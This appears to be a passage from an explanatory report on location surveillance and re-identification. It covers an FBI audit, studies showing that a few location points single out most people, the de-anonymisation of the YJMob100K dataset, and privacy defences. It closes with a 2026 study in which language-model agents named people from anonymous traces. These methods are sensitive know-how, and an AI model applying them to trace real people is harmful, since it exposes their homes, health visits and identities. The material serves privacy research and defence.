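The Inspector General's 2022 memo described the FBI's response to the threat as "disjointed and inconsistent". In January 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, made ubiquitous technical surveillance a "Tier 1 Enterprise Risk" and ordered an internal review. The FBI gave the job to a committee of about 30 people, mostly senior executives from its divisions. It called the committee a red team, although in security work that term usually means a group that plays the attacker. The committee had to find weaknesses in every division, plan how to reduce them and report to the director.

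A year later the auditors asked for the committee's analysis of weaknesses and received a single page. It covered three of the committee's six categories, without details, and included questions such as whether existing policies and training were sufficient. The FBI later said the page was only an outline.

The FBI's Counterintelligence Division had already produced a much more detailed study. *Anatomy of a Case* worked through a typical investigation and listed where surveillance could expose it. Few people had seen the document because it was so sensitive, and the office running the red team learned of it only when the auditors asked about it in February 2023. The division presented it to the committee the next month, but the committee continued to focus on broad gaps in policy and training. A list of the FBI's weaknesses would be very useful to an adversary, but the group responsible for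 fixing them presumably needed to see it.

The auditors found the committee's draft plan too focused on short-term tasks. The FBI had also begun a longer-term strategy, but its outline did not name officials with the authority to carry it out or establish who would take charge in an incident. After finishing their main fieldwork, the auditors learned of a data breach. Most details of the breach remain blacked out. The auditors blamed it partly on practices the FBI had already identified as poor, and doubted that the committee's plan would leave the bureau much better prepared for another.

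Training had improved more. The FBI introduced a 45-minute awareness course that all employees must take every two years, and new agents and analysts get a two-hour session in their basic training. The advanced courses remained optional and had few places. The FBI's Directorate of Intelligence asked the Justice Department for money and staff to expand them in both the 2025 and 2026 budget requests, but was unsuccessful each time.

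The audit ended with four recommendations, to which the FBI replied in March 2025:

| Recommendation | The FBI's reply | What the Inspector General still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Include every known weakness in the final plan | It had matched each item in *Anatomy of a Case* to the plan, and accepted some risks | An approved, final plan |
| Finish the strategy, coordinate the units involved and give named officials authority | It was still consulting its divisions | The finished strategy, with officials able to carry it out |
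| Set a clear line of authority for incidents | The deputy director already had the authority | A written policy confirming this |
| Assess whether it can expand advanced training | It had created two new courses but lacked money for more | More places, or a plan for using the money available |

The auditors recorded that the FBI "neither concurred nor disagreed" with the four recommendations but promised corrective action. In a press release about the audit, DOJ OIG (2025) said the FBI had agreed with all four.

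None of the audit's recommendations concerns Mexico City's cameras or phone networks, which the FBI has no power to secure. The bureau can mainly change how its own people behave, which is probably why so much of the audit is about training.

### Since the audit

The Inspector General's page for the audit gives the number of recommendations but not whether the FBI has completed them. The strategy was apparently still unfinished in September 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Warns About Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2026), a blog post about a second audit that covers the rest of the Justice Department. By then the FBI had done a bureau-wide assessment but was still working on its plan and training.

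The second audit, DOJ OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Department of Justice’s Efforts to Mitigate the Effects*, examined how the department protects its operations and staff from the same threat. According to Bureaucracy Times, the department had no common definition of ubiquitous technical surveillance and no office responsible for coordinating a response. Of 16 agencies and units that the auditors interviewed outside the FBI, only a counterintelligence unit at the Drug Enforcement Administration had written its own definition. The department named 46 courses it thought might be relevant, but the auditors found that none explained the threat or how to protect against it. Seven of the courses were mandatory, and fewer than 1% of staff outside the FBI had taken part in the other 39. These gaps matter because other agencies in the department also rely on informants, and a cartel can look for the agency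 that protects them least.

MS-ISAC, an organisation that helps American state and local governments with cybersecurity, has also issued advice for local police. *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025) opens by citing the FBI audit and recommends stricter cybersecurity standards, rules for phones and radios, guidance on what officers put online, and dedicated programmes to counter the threat.

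Rules for phones are hard to follow when the official phone can't do the job. A separate investigation by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that Secret Service agents routinely used personal phones for work, even during protective operations, because their government phones lacked key capabilities, as DiMolfetta reported in June 2026 in *Secret Service phone security lapses put US officials at risk, watchdog says*. More awareness training would do little about that, since the government phones would still lack those capabilities.

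## How few location points single out one person

The hacker in Mexico City knew whose phone to follow. But someone who buys or steals a large set of location traces without names can see people's movements without knowing who they are. The dataset's uniqueness, which many papers call "unicity", measures how easily a few known points single out one person. A point is one place at one time, such as the church at 7 p.m. on Thursday.

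To measure uniqueness, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, draw a few points at random from a person's trace and check whether any other trace contains them all. For a dataset of N people and p known points, the formula is

U(p) = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) ÷ N

where u₁ is the chance that p points drawn at random from the first person's trace appear together in nobody else's, u₂ is the same chance for the second person, and so on.

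### Five traces, counted by hand

Suppose a dataset holds five traces from one Thursday, including Joan's, with three points in each:

| Trace | 9 a.m. | 1 p.m. | 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Joan) | Office park | High Street | Church |
| 2 | Office park | High Street | Gym |
| 3 | Office park | Hospital | Gym |
| 4 | School | High Street | Church |
| 5 | School | Hospital | Cinema |

Of the 15 points in the table, only the cinema at 7 p.m. appears in a single trace. A randomly chosen point therefore singles out one person 1 time in 15, so U(1) is about 7%.

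Each trace contains three pairs of points. Joan's office park and High Street also fit trace 2, and her High Street and church also fit trace 4, but only Joan was at both the office park and the church. One of her three pairs isolates her, so her u is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for trace 2, 2/3 for traces 3 and 4, and 1 for trace 5. The five values add up to 3, so their average, U(2), is 60%. With all three points, every row is different, so U(3) is 100%.

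Joan's office and church are both busy, but few people go to both. Blurring the map stops helping her once three points are known. If it showed the gym and the cinema as one leisure district, U(1) would fall to zero and U(2) to 47%, but U(3) would stay at 100%.

### From home and work to any four points

Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), counted how many American workers share the same home and workplace, which are usually the easiest anchor places to find in a trace. They used synthetic records for 103 million workers in 42 states, which the Census Bureau had generated to preserve real commuting patterns without exposing anyone. Three separately generated versions of the data gave nearly identical results.

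When home and workplace were each located to a census block, which in towns is usually a city block, the median worker was the only person with that combination. When they were located to a census tract, an area comparable to a ZIP code, the median worker shared the combination with 20 others. A typical tract is home to nearly 1,500 workers, so adding the workplace makes the group much smaller. Most people shared their combination with a large group only when the locations were whole counties, where the median group size was 34,980.

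Zang and Bolot (2011), in *Anonymization Of Location Data Does Not Work*, studied more than 30 billion phone records from 25 million American users. They ranked each user's most-visited places, of which the top two are probably home and work. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, the two most-visited masts were enough to single out up to 35% of users. This is lower than the block-level result, presumably because a mast covers much more ground than a city block.

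An observer might know places other than a person's home and work. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues tested how many random points from a person's location trace were needed to single that person out. They used 15 months of records for 1.5 million phone users in a small European country, as described in MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?* The records showed only the mast a phone used and the hour. Four points still singled out 95% of the people tested, and the hardest case needed 11. Two points were enough for about half, according to *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), a survey of such attacks.

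The team also derived a formula for how uniqueness falls as the data get coarser, and it falls slowly. Records that placed each phone only within a 15-hour span, or only somewhere among 15 neighbouring masts, would still single out half the people. A 15-hour span can't separate lunch from an evening out, so by then the data have lost much of their value for studying daily life while half the people in them remain exposed. (Replacing real dates and coordinates with relative ones is another defence, which *Breaking Anonymity at Scale* (2025) examines using traces from 100,000 people in Japan.)

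Results vary across other datasets. The survey reports that four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million credit card users, and that high earners were 1.7 times as prone to being singled out as low earners, perhaps because they visit a wider variety of shops. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) reports that four points singled out about 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, and that more points hardly raised that figure. Only 37% of the Shenzhen users made frequent calls, compared with 80% in the American data, and people who rarely call leave few records to match.

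### Whether a bigger crowd hides people

Farzanehfar and colleagues found that four known points singled out 98% of people in three months of call records from one million people. Three points singled out 93%, down from 98% among 100,000 people. The study tested critics' argument that high uniqueness figures came from datasets that were too small, since people are easier to single out in a small crowd. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

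They also found a flaw in El Emam's method, which assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one double. In a sample of 200,000 of the million people, two points singled out 86%. A person's double would fall outside that sample 80% of the time, so the method solves *a* + 0.8(1 − *a*) = 0.86, where *a* is the share of people who are truly unique. That gives 30% for the full million, but the measured figure was about 70%.

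For larger populations, the team built a statistical model that generates artificial traces from the hours at which people use their phones, how they divide their time among ten usual places, how many records each person leaves, and a map of the masts. With four known points, the model estimates that 93% of people would be unique in a dataset of 60 million. It probably overestimates slightly, because its estimate for 20 million people is about 99%, higher than the 98% measured for one million, and uniqueness should only fall as a dataset grows. Across 63 versions of the model with different assumptions, the lowest estimate for 20 million people was 43%.

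A separate proof gives a lower bound by showing that each extra person reduces uniqueness by less than the person before. A straight line continued from the last measurements must therefore lie below the true curve. Near one million people, uniqueness with four points was falling by about 0.13 percentage points for every additional 100,000 people. Continuing at that rate from 98% gives a lower bound of 22% for about 60 million people. With five points, the bound is 87%. The proof assumes that people move independently, which isn't true of couples, but this should matter little in a whole country. The real figure for four points is probably much closer to 93% than to 22%, because the decline almost certainly slows as the population grows.

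### Recognising someone in a different month

Identifying someone from four location points doesn't require AI, since finding the traces that contain those points is an ordinary database search. But the points have to come from the period the dataset covers. A sighting of someone in June can't be matched to records from March. Learned models avoid this limit by recognising a person's habits.

In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) identified people from their phone records without using any locations. The records covered 43,606 customers of a mobile operator over 35 weeks and showed who called or texted whom, when, and how long the calls lasted. The researchers trained a neural network to turn each person's week into an embedding, with weeks from the same person close together and weeks from different people far apart. They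 then took a later week from a known person and looked for the nearest match among all 43,606 unnamed customers.

With only the target's own calls and texts, the nearest match was the right person 15% of the time. Adding the calls and texts of the target's contacts raised this to 52%, and the right person was among the ten nearest matches 77% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. Accuracy fell to 24% when the two weeks being compared were 20 weeks apart. It also dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests the network had learned people's ordinary weekly routines.

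The researchers ran a 2014 method on the same data. It trained a simpler classifier on hand-picked features and identified 0.3% of customers. Giving it the new study's behavioural features raised this to 8.3%. The new model identified 52%, so most of the improvement came from its neural network rather than from better inputs.

The 52% result also depends on what data the attacker has. A phone company or an intelligence agency can see the calls of a target's contacts, but a thief with one stolen phone can't, so 15% is the better guide to what the thief could do. In a smaller test using Bluetooth records of which phones had come near each other, the model recognised 26% of 587 university students from direct contacts alone.

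The study also tested whether the model could tell if two records belonged to the same person. It identified 99% of the true pairs, with a false positive rate of 5%. This result is far less impressive than it looks, because someone who applied the test to every customer in the dataset would probably find the right person along with about 2,180 wrong ones.

### How accuracy falls as the population grows

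Comparing 26% of 587 students with 15% of 43,606 customers is hard because a larger population contains more people who resemble the target. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a way to predict how population size affects correctness, the share of people whom a technique matches to the right record.

In the simplest case, an attacker guesses among people who look identical in the data. If an attacker knows everyone's 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. points in the five-trace example, Joan and the owner of trace 2 look the same, so a guess about either is right half the time. The other three are always right. Correctness is (½ + ½ + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 80%, which is the number of distinguishable groups divided by the number of people. For *n* people drawn from a wider population, the expected value is

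κ(*n*) = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ]

where πᵢ is the share of the population in group *i*. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *n* people belongs to that group, and Σ means adding this up over every group. As *n* grows, newcomers increasingly land in groups that already have members, and correctness falls.

Researchers rarely know the size of every group, so the model summarises the sizes with two numbers. Entropy describes how much the data reveal about a person on average, and tail complexity describes how many rare groups there are. When there are many rare groups, correctness falls slowly as more people are added, because the newcomers often belong to new groups, but when there are few, a technique can look nearly perfect in a small test and then fail quickly in a larger population.

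Both numbers can be estimated from a few small tests. Suppose a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000. The scaling law predicts that it will be right about 21% of the time among 10,000, whereas another 19-point drop would give 61%. The team checked its predictions against 476 measured curves. When it extrapolated to populations ten times larger, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching on details such as age and postcode, and 10 points for machine-learning methods. The error for machine-learning methods rose to 23 points when the team extrapolated a thousandfold.

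Techniques that work equally well among 100 people can differ sharply in accuracy among larger groups. Matching people by their direct calls and texts, as in the 15% result, loses accuracy quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates, and so does recognising authors by their writing style. A face recognition model is forecast to pick the right person from a single photograph 62% of the time among all 7.53 billion people, but this is only a rough guide because it extends a test on one million faces more than 7,000-fold. Rocher and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that location traces still identify people well in large populations. In Joan's case, her face and her movements that week would probably still identify her in a national database, but her call list alone probably wouldn't.

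### Being singled out and being named

To name the owner of a unique trace, an attacker has to know some of that person's whereabouts from another source. Most uniqueness studies assume this knowledge. They draw the known points from the same trace they are trying to find, so every point matches perfectly. The 2019 survey describes this as the best case for an attacker and unlikely in practice. Someone who saw Joan at church at seven could not use that sighting to find her in call records unless she had used her phone around then, though her weather app's location data has fewer such gaps.

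Tests that match two separate sources have much lower success rates. In one test described in the survey, Wang and colleagues tried to match records of more than two million mobile subscribers to the locations of social media users, including 56,000 on Weibo, a Chinese network. Existing methods were right well under 20% of the time, even with tens of known points per person. A new method that allowed for gaps and mismatches reached 40%. One of the existing methods had earlier achieved up to 95% precision, but in tests of no more than 1,717 people.

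Golle and Partridge anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that a unique pair of home and workplace may not identify anyone if no directory connects it to a name. But nobody can tell in advance which directories an attacker will have, so they recommended assuming that any unique link will be found. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to publish a dataset, but it isn't an estimate of how many people an attacker would name. In an earlier experiment that they cite, Krumm took two weeks of car GPS data from 172 people and could name only a little over 5% of them.

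The outside knowledge is easy to get for some people. The survey describes how a researcher, Tockar, matched New York taxi records without passenger names to gossip-blog reports of celebrities getting in and out of cabs. Gossip blogs don't cover most people, but many people post about where they are.

The attacker may also not know whether the person is in the data. Suppose an attacker sees a colleague of Joan's at the office park at nine and at the church at seven, but the colleague doesn't have the weather app. If Joan's is the only trace that fits, the attacker could mistake it for the colleague's. Exact matching assumes that the attacker knows the target is in the dataset, and *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption crucial.

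The main published reply, *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019), showed that a small sample is enough to estimate how likely a person is to be unique in the whole population. If nobody else in the country fits the description, a match must be the right person. Their model estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. These attributes weren't location points, but the same reasoning applies to location traces.

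Suppose a phone company holds traces for a random third of a country's 60 million people, and an attacker has four accurate points for someone who may or may not be a customer. If 93% of the population is unique on those points and everyone else shares theirs with exactly one other person, a lone match is the target about 95% of the time. When the target isn't a customer, the search usually finds nobody. If only 22% of the population is unique, as in the lower bound, a lone match is the target about 59% of the time. The objection therefore matters much less when a large share of the whole population is unique, as long as the attacker's points are accurate.

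Learned models can also estimate which of their own matches are likely to be correct. Tournier and de Montjoye's *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) describes a method that compares habits across separate periods, ranks the candidates and estimates the chance that the match is right. An attacker who discards the doubtful matches may be able to use a method that is right only 40% of the time overall. A person wrongly matched with high confidence would be worse off, because the attacker would have less reason to check.

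## Whether removing identifiers protects movement data

Companies that publish movement data usually remove people's names, and some hide more. A Japanese release in 2024 also concealed the city and the dates. Researchers have since recovered both, although they did not name anyone.

### How researchers recognised Nagoya

*YJMob100K* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset meant to give researchers a common test for software that predicts movement. It contains about 111.5 million records, covering 75 days, from the phones of 100,000 people who used Yahoo Japan's apps. The team replaced each position with a square 500 metres across on an unlabelled grid, each time with a half-hour slot, and each date with a number from 0 to 74. Every person kept a user number, so the data were pseudonymised. New York University's ethics board decided the work fell outside its remit because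 the release left out the real dates and coordinates.

Hiding the city failed because a map of where 100,000 phones spend their time is also a rough population map, with a dense centre, lines along the main roads and empty patches over water. Pintér (2024), in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, recognised two of these patches as Ise Bay and Mikawa Bay, near Nagoya. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, compared the released data with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya was clearly the best match.

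Blurring the map further would have done little to hide the city. Pintér could still locate the grid after enlarging the squares to four kilometres, and the same approach worked on data from Toronto, London and Helsinki. The city was recognisable because the data closely matched the census, which also made the data useful. Yabe and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.967 between their data and the census populations of cities and towns as evidence that the sample was representative.

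The dates could be recovered because most of a city takes the same days off. Movement peaks sharply in the morning and evening on working days but not on weekends, which reveals the day of the week. Four Mondays and a Tuesday in the release looked like weekends. Japan had a Tuesday holiday on 22 October 2019 for the new emperor's enthronement, and 15 September 2019 is the only start date between 2015 and 2024 that fits all five days.

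With that start date, day 27 falls on 12 October, when Typhoon Hagibis struck and activity collapsed. Yabe and colleagues had advised users to ignore day 27 because of a natural disaster they declined to name. The method misclassified one ordinary Wednesday in November as a day off. But crowds at a Nagoya exhibition centre matched the dates of six events there, including a motor show, so the start date is hardly in doubt.

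Mishra and colleagues say their alignment of the map is accurate to the metre, while Pintér says his is accurate to 500 metres at best. The difference matters little for the people in the data, because each record still gives only a 500-metre square. If Joan were in the release, her Wednesday records would place her in a square that contains the kidney clinic and everything around it.

### How exposed the 100,000 people are

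Mishra and colleagues then found that home and work together singled out about 68% of people. Adding the place a person visited most often after those two raised the figure to about 91%, and adding the next most visited place as well raised it to about 98%. When they used random points instead of regular places, one point (a square and a half-hour) singled out 13% of people and two points singled out 97%.

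These percentages measure how many people are unique in the data, and the team chose on ethical grounds not to trace or name anyone. Identifying the city didn't change the percentages, because people are just as unique on an unlabelled grid. But it lets an outsider use ordinary knowledge, such as an employer's address or a photograph from the motor show, to search for a particular person.

That search would often fail or find the wrong person. Pintér estimates that the release covers about 1% of the area's residents, and Yabe and colleagues estimate about 5%, so most people an attacker might look for aren't in it. Even if only one person in the release has a particular pair of home and work squares, many people in the city may share it, much like the pairs of census tracts that Golle and Partridge studied. An attacker who knew only those two squares would therefore have weak evidence of a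 match, but it would strengthen quickly with each additional place the person regularly visits.

Mishra and colleagues also looked at squares containing sensitive places, such as hospitals, churches, nightclubs and party offices. Among people who ever entered such a square, the three they visited most were enough to single out more than half. This is less serious than it sounds, because the sensitive places included pharmacies and shrines, and someone who enters a square may be visiting the bakery next door.

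The team reported its findings to the publishers and to Japan's data protection regulator. Neither Pintér nor Mishra's team reported harm to anyone in the data. Even if the publishers withdrew the release, they could not recall copies already downloaded.

### Trips without user numbers

The user numbers made YJMob100K much easier to exploit, because they link a person's movements on different days. Some publishers remove such numbers and release each trip separately. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, Ströbl and Kapp (2025) tested whether software could still group trips by person using only the ordinary regularities of city life, such as starting the day from home.

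The researchers used 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin, mostly students, and 5,101 trips by 73 people in Beijing, many of them Microsoft employees. They assumed that an attacker knew four random points from one person's trips and wanted the rest. They measured the attacker's success with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of the person's trips recovered. The median score was 0.72 in Berlin and 0.28 in Beijing.

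The risk varied widely from person to person. For the most exposed quarter of people in Berlin, the software found about 18 of a typical person's 21 trips and added one that belonged to someone else. For the most exposed quarter of people in Beijing, it found about 75 of 113 trips and added 22 wrong ones. In the Beijing data, people who went to places that few others visited tended to be easier to follow. The number of trips a person contributed made no significant difference in either city.

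Fitness apps often cut off the beginning and end of each trip to hide the user's home. Removing 100 to 300 metres from each end lowered the median score in Berlin by 0.15 but slightly raised it in Beijing, so a publisher can't rely on trimming. The results show that removing user numbers does not reliably prevent a person's trips from being linked, but both groups were too small and socially uniform to give a risk figure for a large public release.

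### Phones that keep changing their identifiers

Phones use a similar but more active protection, changing the temporary identifiers they use to communicate with mobile masts, Wi-Fi equipment and Bluetooth devices. These changes are meant to stop a listener from following one phone for long. But the identifiers change at different times, so a listener can use one that has stayed the same to link the old and new values of another. *CROSSLINK* (Dutta, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a listener could follow a phone by combining its identifiers.

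In a simulation of 512 pedestrians over two hours, the researchers' software recovered the complete trace of 83%, compared with 22% from Bluetooth alone, the best single source. The simulation assumed receivers throughout the district and fairly accurate distance estimates. When it included the occasional large errors found in real streets, the share fell to 61%, or to 0.9% if the software made no allowance for them. A listener in a real city would probably recover fewer than 83% of complete traces.

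The physical evidence comes from 12 phones in a laboratory. When the software combined two kinds of signal, it correctly linked 75% of mobile-network identifiers, up from 25%, and 71% of Bluetooth identifiers, up from 62%. The team did not follow any member of the public or connect a trace to a name.

Each phone can partly protect its owner by changing all its identifiers at the same moment. When the simulated phones did this every ten minutes, 254 of the 512 people remained fully traceable, compared with 54 when they did it every three minutes. Better protection would require neighbouring phones to change together, so that a listener couldn't tell which new identifier belonged to which phone, but coordinating strangers' phones is difficult. Dutta and colleagues recommended synchronised identifier changes to Google and Apple and were awaiting a response when they published.

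### Hiding people in groups

If removing identifiers isn't enough, a publisher can alter the locations. A common approach is k-anonymity, which requires every record to match at least *k* − 1 others. In the earlier five-trace example, Joan's trace differs from trace 2 only at 7 p.m., when she was at church and the other person was at the gym. If the publisher writes "church or gym" for both, the two traces become identical and each person is hidden in a group of two.

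Grouping people whose records match is easy with three points per person. YJMob100K has about 1,115 points per person, so almost no two people match, and a publisher would have to blur nearly all the data to form groups. Gadotti and colleagues conclude that protecting records one person at a time is generally hard, if not impossible, when the data are this rich. These techniques mostly depend on deciding in advance which details an attacker might know, and an attacker might know any point in a location trace.

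Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues pointed out in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) that the protection also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows that Joan never goes to the gym can narrow "church or gym" to "church". And if everyone in her group spent Wednesday afternoon at the kidney clinic, the attacker learns that she was there without knowing which trace is hers.

Blurred locations reveal more in sequence than separately. If someone is in one large area at noon and another at five past, only some pairs of exact places are close enough to travel between in that time. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Learning to Attack*, trained a model to exploit this on four sets of real and artificial traces. Its average error was 22 to 31% smaller than that of random guesses within each published area. This is a modest gain over a weak baseline, and on Porto taxi data the model's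 worst errors were no better than those of random guessing. Still, a publisher who checks each location on its own will overestimate how well the data is protected.

### Differential privacy and the cost of noise

Differential privacy is designed to work whatever the attacker already knows. Suppose that D and D′ are two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's data, and that M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every possible result *v*,

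Pr[M(D) = v] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) = v]

Any published result is then almost as likely without Joan's data as with them, so an attacker can learn little from it about her in particular. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.72.

Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise. One person can change an hourly headcount by at most one, and for such a count the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1 ÷ ε. This matters much less for large counts than for small ones:

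| ε | Average error | Station with 10,000 people | Clinic with 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person | 0.01% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10 people | 0.1% | 250% |
| 0.01 | 100 people | 1% | 2,500% |

A transport planner could use any of the station figures. The clinic figure at ε = 0.1 is deliberately unusable, because a count of four reveals a good deal about each person counted.

The publisher must add more noise when the same people appear in many counts. Hourly figures for 75 days make 1,800 counts, and the simplest rule adds up the ε of each one. To keep Joan's total at 1, the publisher must give each count an ε of 1/1,800, which makes the average error 1,800 people. Even the station figure is then off by an average of 18%. More careful accounting needs less noise, but long, detailed records always use up the allowance faster than short ones.

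A headcount involves many people, but somebody asking an app for nearby restaurants sends only their own position. Full differential privacy would make that position nearly independent of where the person is, which would also make the answer useless. Andrés and colleagues therefore proposed geo-indistinguishability, which lets the protection weaken with distance. For any two true locations x₁ and x₂ no more than a distance *r* apart, and any reported location *y*, it requires

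Pr[y | x₁] ≤ exp(ε × r) × Pr[y | x₂]

Here ε is measured per unit of distance. If ε is 1 per kilometre, a user at one of two places 100 metres apart is at most about 1.1 times as likely to produce a given report as a user at the other. For places ten kilometres apart, the limit is about 22,000 times. The app can tell that its user is in Paris rather than London, but it can't reliably identify the street.

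The standard noise for this definition moves each report by an average of 2 ÷ ε, or two kilometres in this case. That is accurate enough for a weather forecast but poor for finding a restaurant on foot. Setting ε to 10 per kilometre cuts the average to 200 metres, but a given report can then be up to 22,000 times as likely from one place as from another a kilometre away.

Repeated reports weaken the protection. Suppose Joan's phone sends one report from home each night for 75 nights, with fresh two-kilometre noise each time. The errors point in random directions and largely cancel out, so the average of the 75 reports will typically lie about 250 metres from her home. Andrés and colleagues recognised that privacy declines as a trace grows longer. Their definition works much better for occasional app queries than for months of movements.

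### What the protections did to YJMob100K

Mishra and colleagues applied geo-indistinguishability to every point in the release, using a setting based on a one-kilometre radius. Nagoya was still the best match, and the error in locating people's homes grew only modestly.

The result for homes is more worrying than the result for cities, because a home can be used to identify the person who lives there. Pintér notes that knowing the area does not by itself threaten anyone's privacy. A city can remain recognisable even if the publisher protects every resident perfectly, since accurate population totals would also reveal it.

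The team also tried randomised response, a form of differential privacy that can run on the phone before anyone else receives the data. For each record, the software keeps the true square with probability exp(ε) ÷ (exp(ε) + *m* − 1), where *m* is the number of squares, and otherwise picks another at random.

At ε = 2 or below, an attacker had difficulty finding people's homes and workplaces, but the population estimates were badly distorted. The estimates were good again at ε = 6 or above, but the attacker could also locate homes and workplaces well. This is mostly because the grid has 40,000 squares, so at ε = 2 the software keeps the true square in only about one record in 5,400. A typical half-hour in YJMob100K holds about 31,000 records, and only about six of them would keep their true location, which is too few for any statistical correction to rebuild a city's movements.

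At ε = 6, the software keeps the true square for about one record in 100. If 400 of Joan's records come from home, about four keep the correct square, while her false records scatter so thinly that most squares receive none. Her home therefore stands out again. The publisher can't solve this by choosing a value in between, because the same regularity makes both the population figures and her home recoverable.

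In the harshest test, the team shuffled the squares separately for each person. This made homes and workplaces very hard to locate and left the data almost useless for analysis. Nagoya was still the leading candidate, but the match was much weaker.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that current techniques can't protect detailed traces without severely reducing the data's usefulness. Their experiments support this conclusion only for methods that alter each record separately. They did not test methods that protect a whole trace at once, partly because the one they considered would need too much computation for a dataset this large.

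They also did not test artificial traces, which software generates to resemble real ones. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (Legendre and Couchot, 2026) examined a group of generators that others had considered private because nobody could link the artificial traces back to users. It presented a way to infer whether a particular person's data was used to build the generator. Artificial data therefore also need testing against attacks.

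Comparing methods by ε alone can also mislead, because two methods with the same ε may protect different things. For example, one may protect a single location and the other that location's place in a longer journey (*Context-Aware Metric Differential Privacy for Vehicle Trajectory Data*, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes suppliers' promises hard to judge. It has published advice on assessing these promises in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

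### Publishing totals and controlling access

Many users of movement data don't need anyone's individual trace. A bus company, for example, needs only the total number of people who travel between two districts at eight in the morning. *Unravelling the spatial directionality of urban mobility* used hourly counts of trips between 500-metre squares in 60 Chinese cities. The phone operator's records represented about 90 million residents, but the researchers received no individual records. An attacker who obtained totals like these would have no trace to match against Joan's home, office and church.

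Totals can still expose people. If only one person travels from Joan's square to the clinic's square at one o'clock every Wednesday, the published figure is 1, and a neighbour may know whose trip it is. Withholding small counts helps, but someone may be able to recover a missing figure by subtracting the others from a larger total. Differential privacy suits this problem because it limits what all the published figures together can reveal, and the noise it adds has little effect on large totals. Gadotti and colleagues recommend combining such formal limits with attempts to break the protection.

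Totals are no use for some research, including the kind YJMob100K was meant for. Software that predicts where a person will go next needs to learn from individual traces, and more than 20 teams entered the contest built on the release. For such work, the data holder can keep the records on its own computers and let approved researchers run their analyses there. Yabe and colleagues did this with the original data behind YJMob100K, which outside institutions could analyse only on the company's servers. The contest could have worked the same way, with teams submitting their software and receiving a score, but this would have meant more work for the company and less freedom for the researchers.

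Controlled access lets the holder refuse a request, record who ran which analysis and stop the project if something goes wrong. But it also requires people to trust the holder, who keeps every exact record. The legal duties that apply to personal data often don't apply to anonymous data, which gives companies a reason to prefer a public release and to overstate how anonymous it is.

None of these methods protects raw data that someone has already stolen. The intruders in Tehran and Mexico City reached the cameras and phone records directly, so they had no noise to remove. A company that publishes only well-protected totals can still lose the original traces to a thief or a dishonest employee. If the phone adds noise before sending its position, the company never receives the exact location and there is less to steal, but this protects only records the phone hasn't yet sent.

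## Language-model agents that name the person behind a location trace

Most location traces show where the phone's owner sleeps. Someone who holds a trace can look up who lives at that address and check which resident works at the other place the phone goes every day. Journalists have linked traces sold by brokers to named people, but the work takes skill and patience, which has protected most phone owners. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether language-model agents could do this work.

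### The Swiss experiment

The researchers recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the use of their home and work addresses. They generated three weeks of artificial location points for each participant rather than using real phone records. Most of the points were clustered around the person's real home and workplace, if they had one. The researchers added invented leisure stops, gaps and positioning errors, using a real dataset from a data broker as a rough guide.

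The agents received each trace without a name. They found the places the person visited regularly, proposed people who might live and work there, and checked those candidates against other information. They used only public sources and did not contact people or set up fake profiles. If the evidence was too weak, the system stopped without giving a name. The researchers withheld the code, the prompts and the traces to prevent misuse. They had developed the system on six other traces and changed nothing after they began the 43 test cases, so they could not have tuned it to those cases.

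Nobody intervened during the searches. An attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average, and the longest took less than half an hour. The 43 attempts cost about $96 in total and finished within a day, with four running at a time.

### How 18 correct names become 95%, 72% or 42%

The researchers also searched the web themselves and judged how far public sources could identify each participant. They concluded that 25 people were identifiable by name, two were traceable only to a household, and 16 were not identifiable. The table compares this judgement with what the agents did:

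| Researchers' judgement | Agents named a person | Agents found only a household | Agents named nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable by name | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Household only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not identifiable | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

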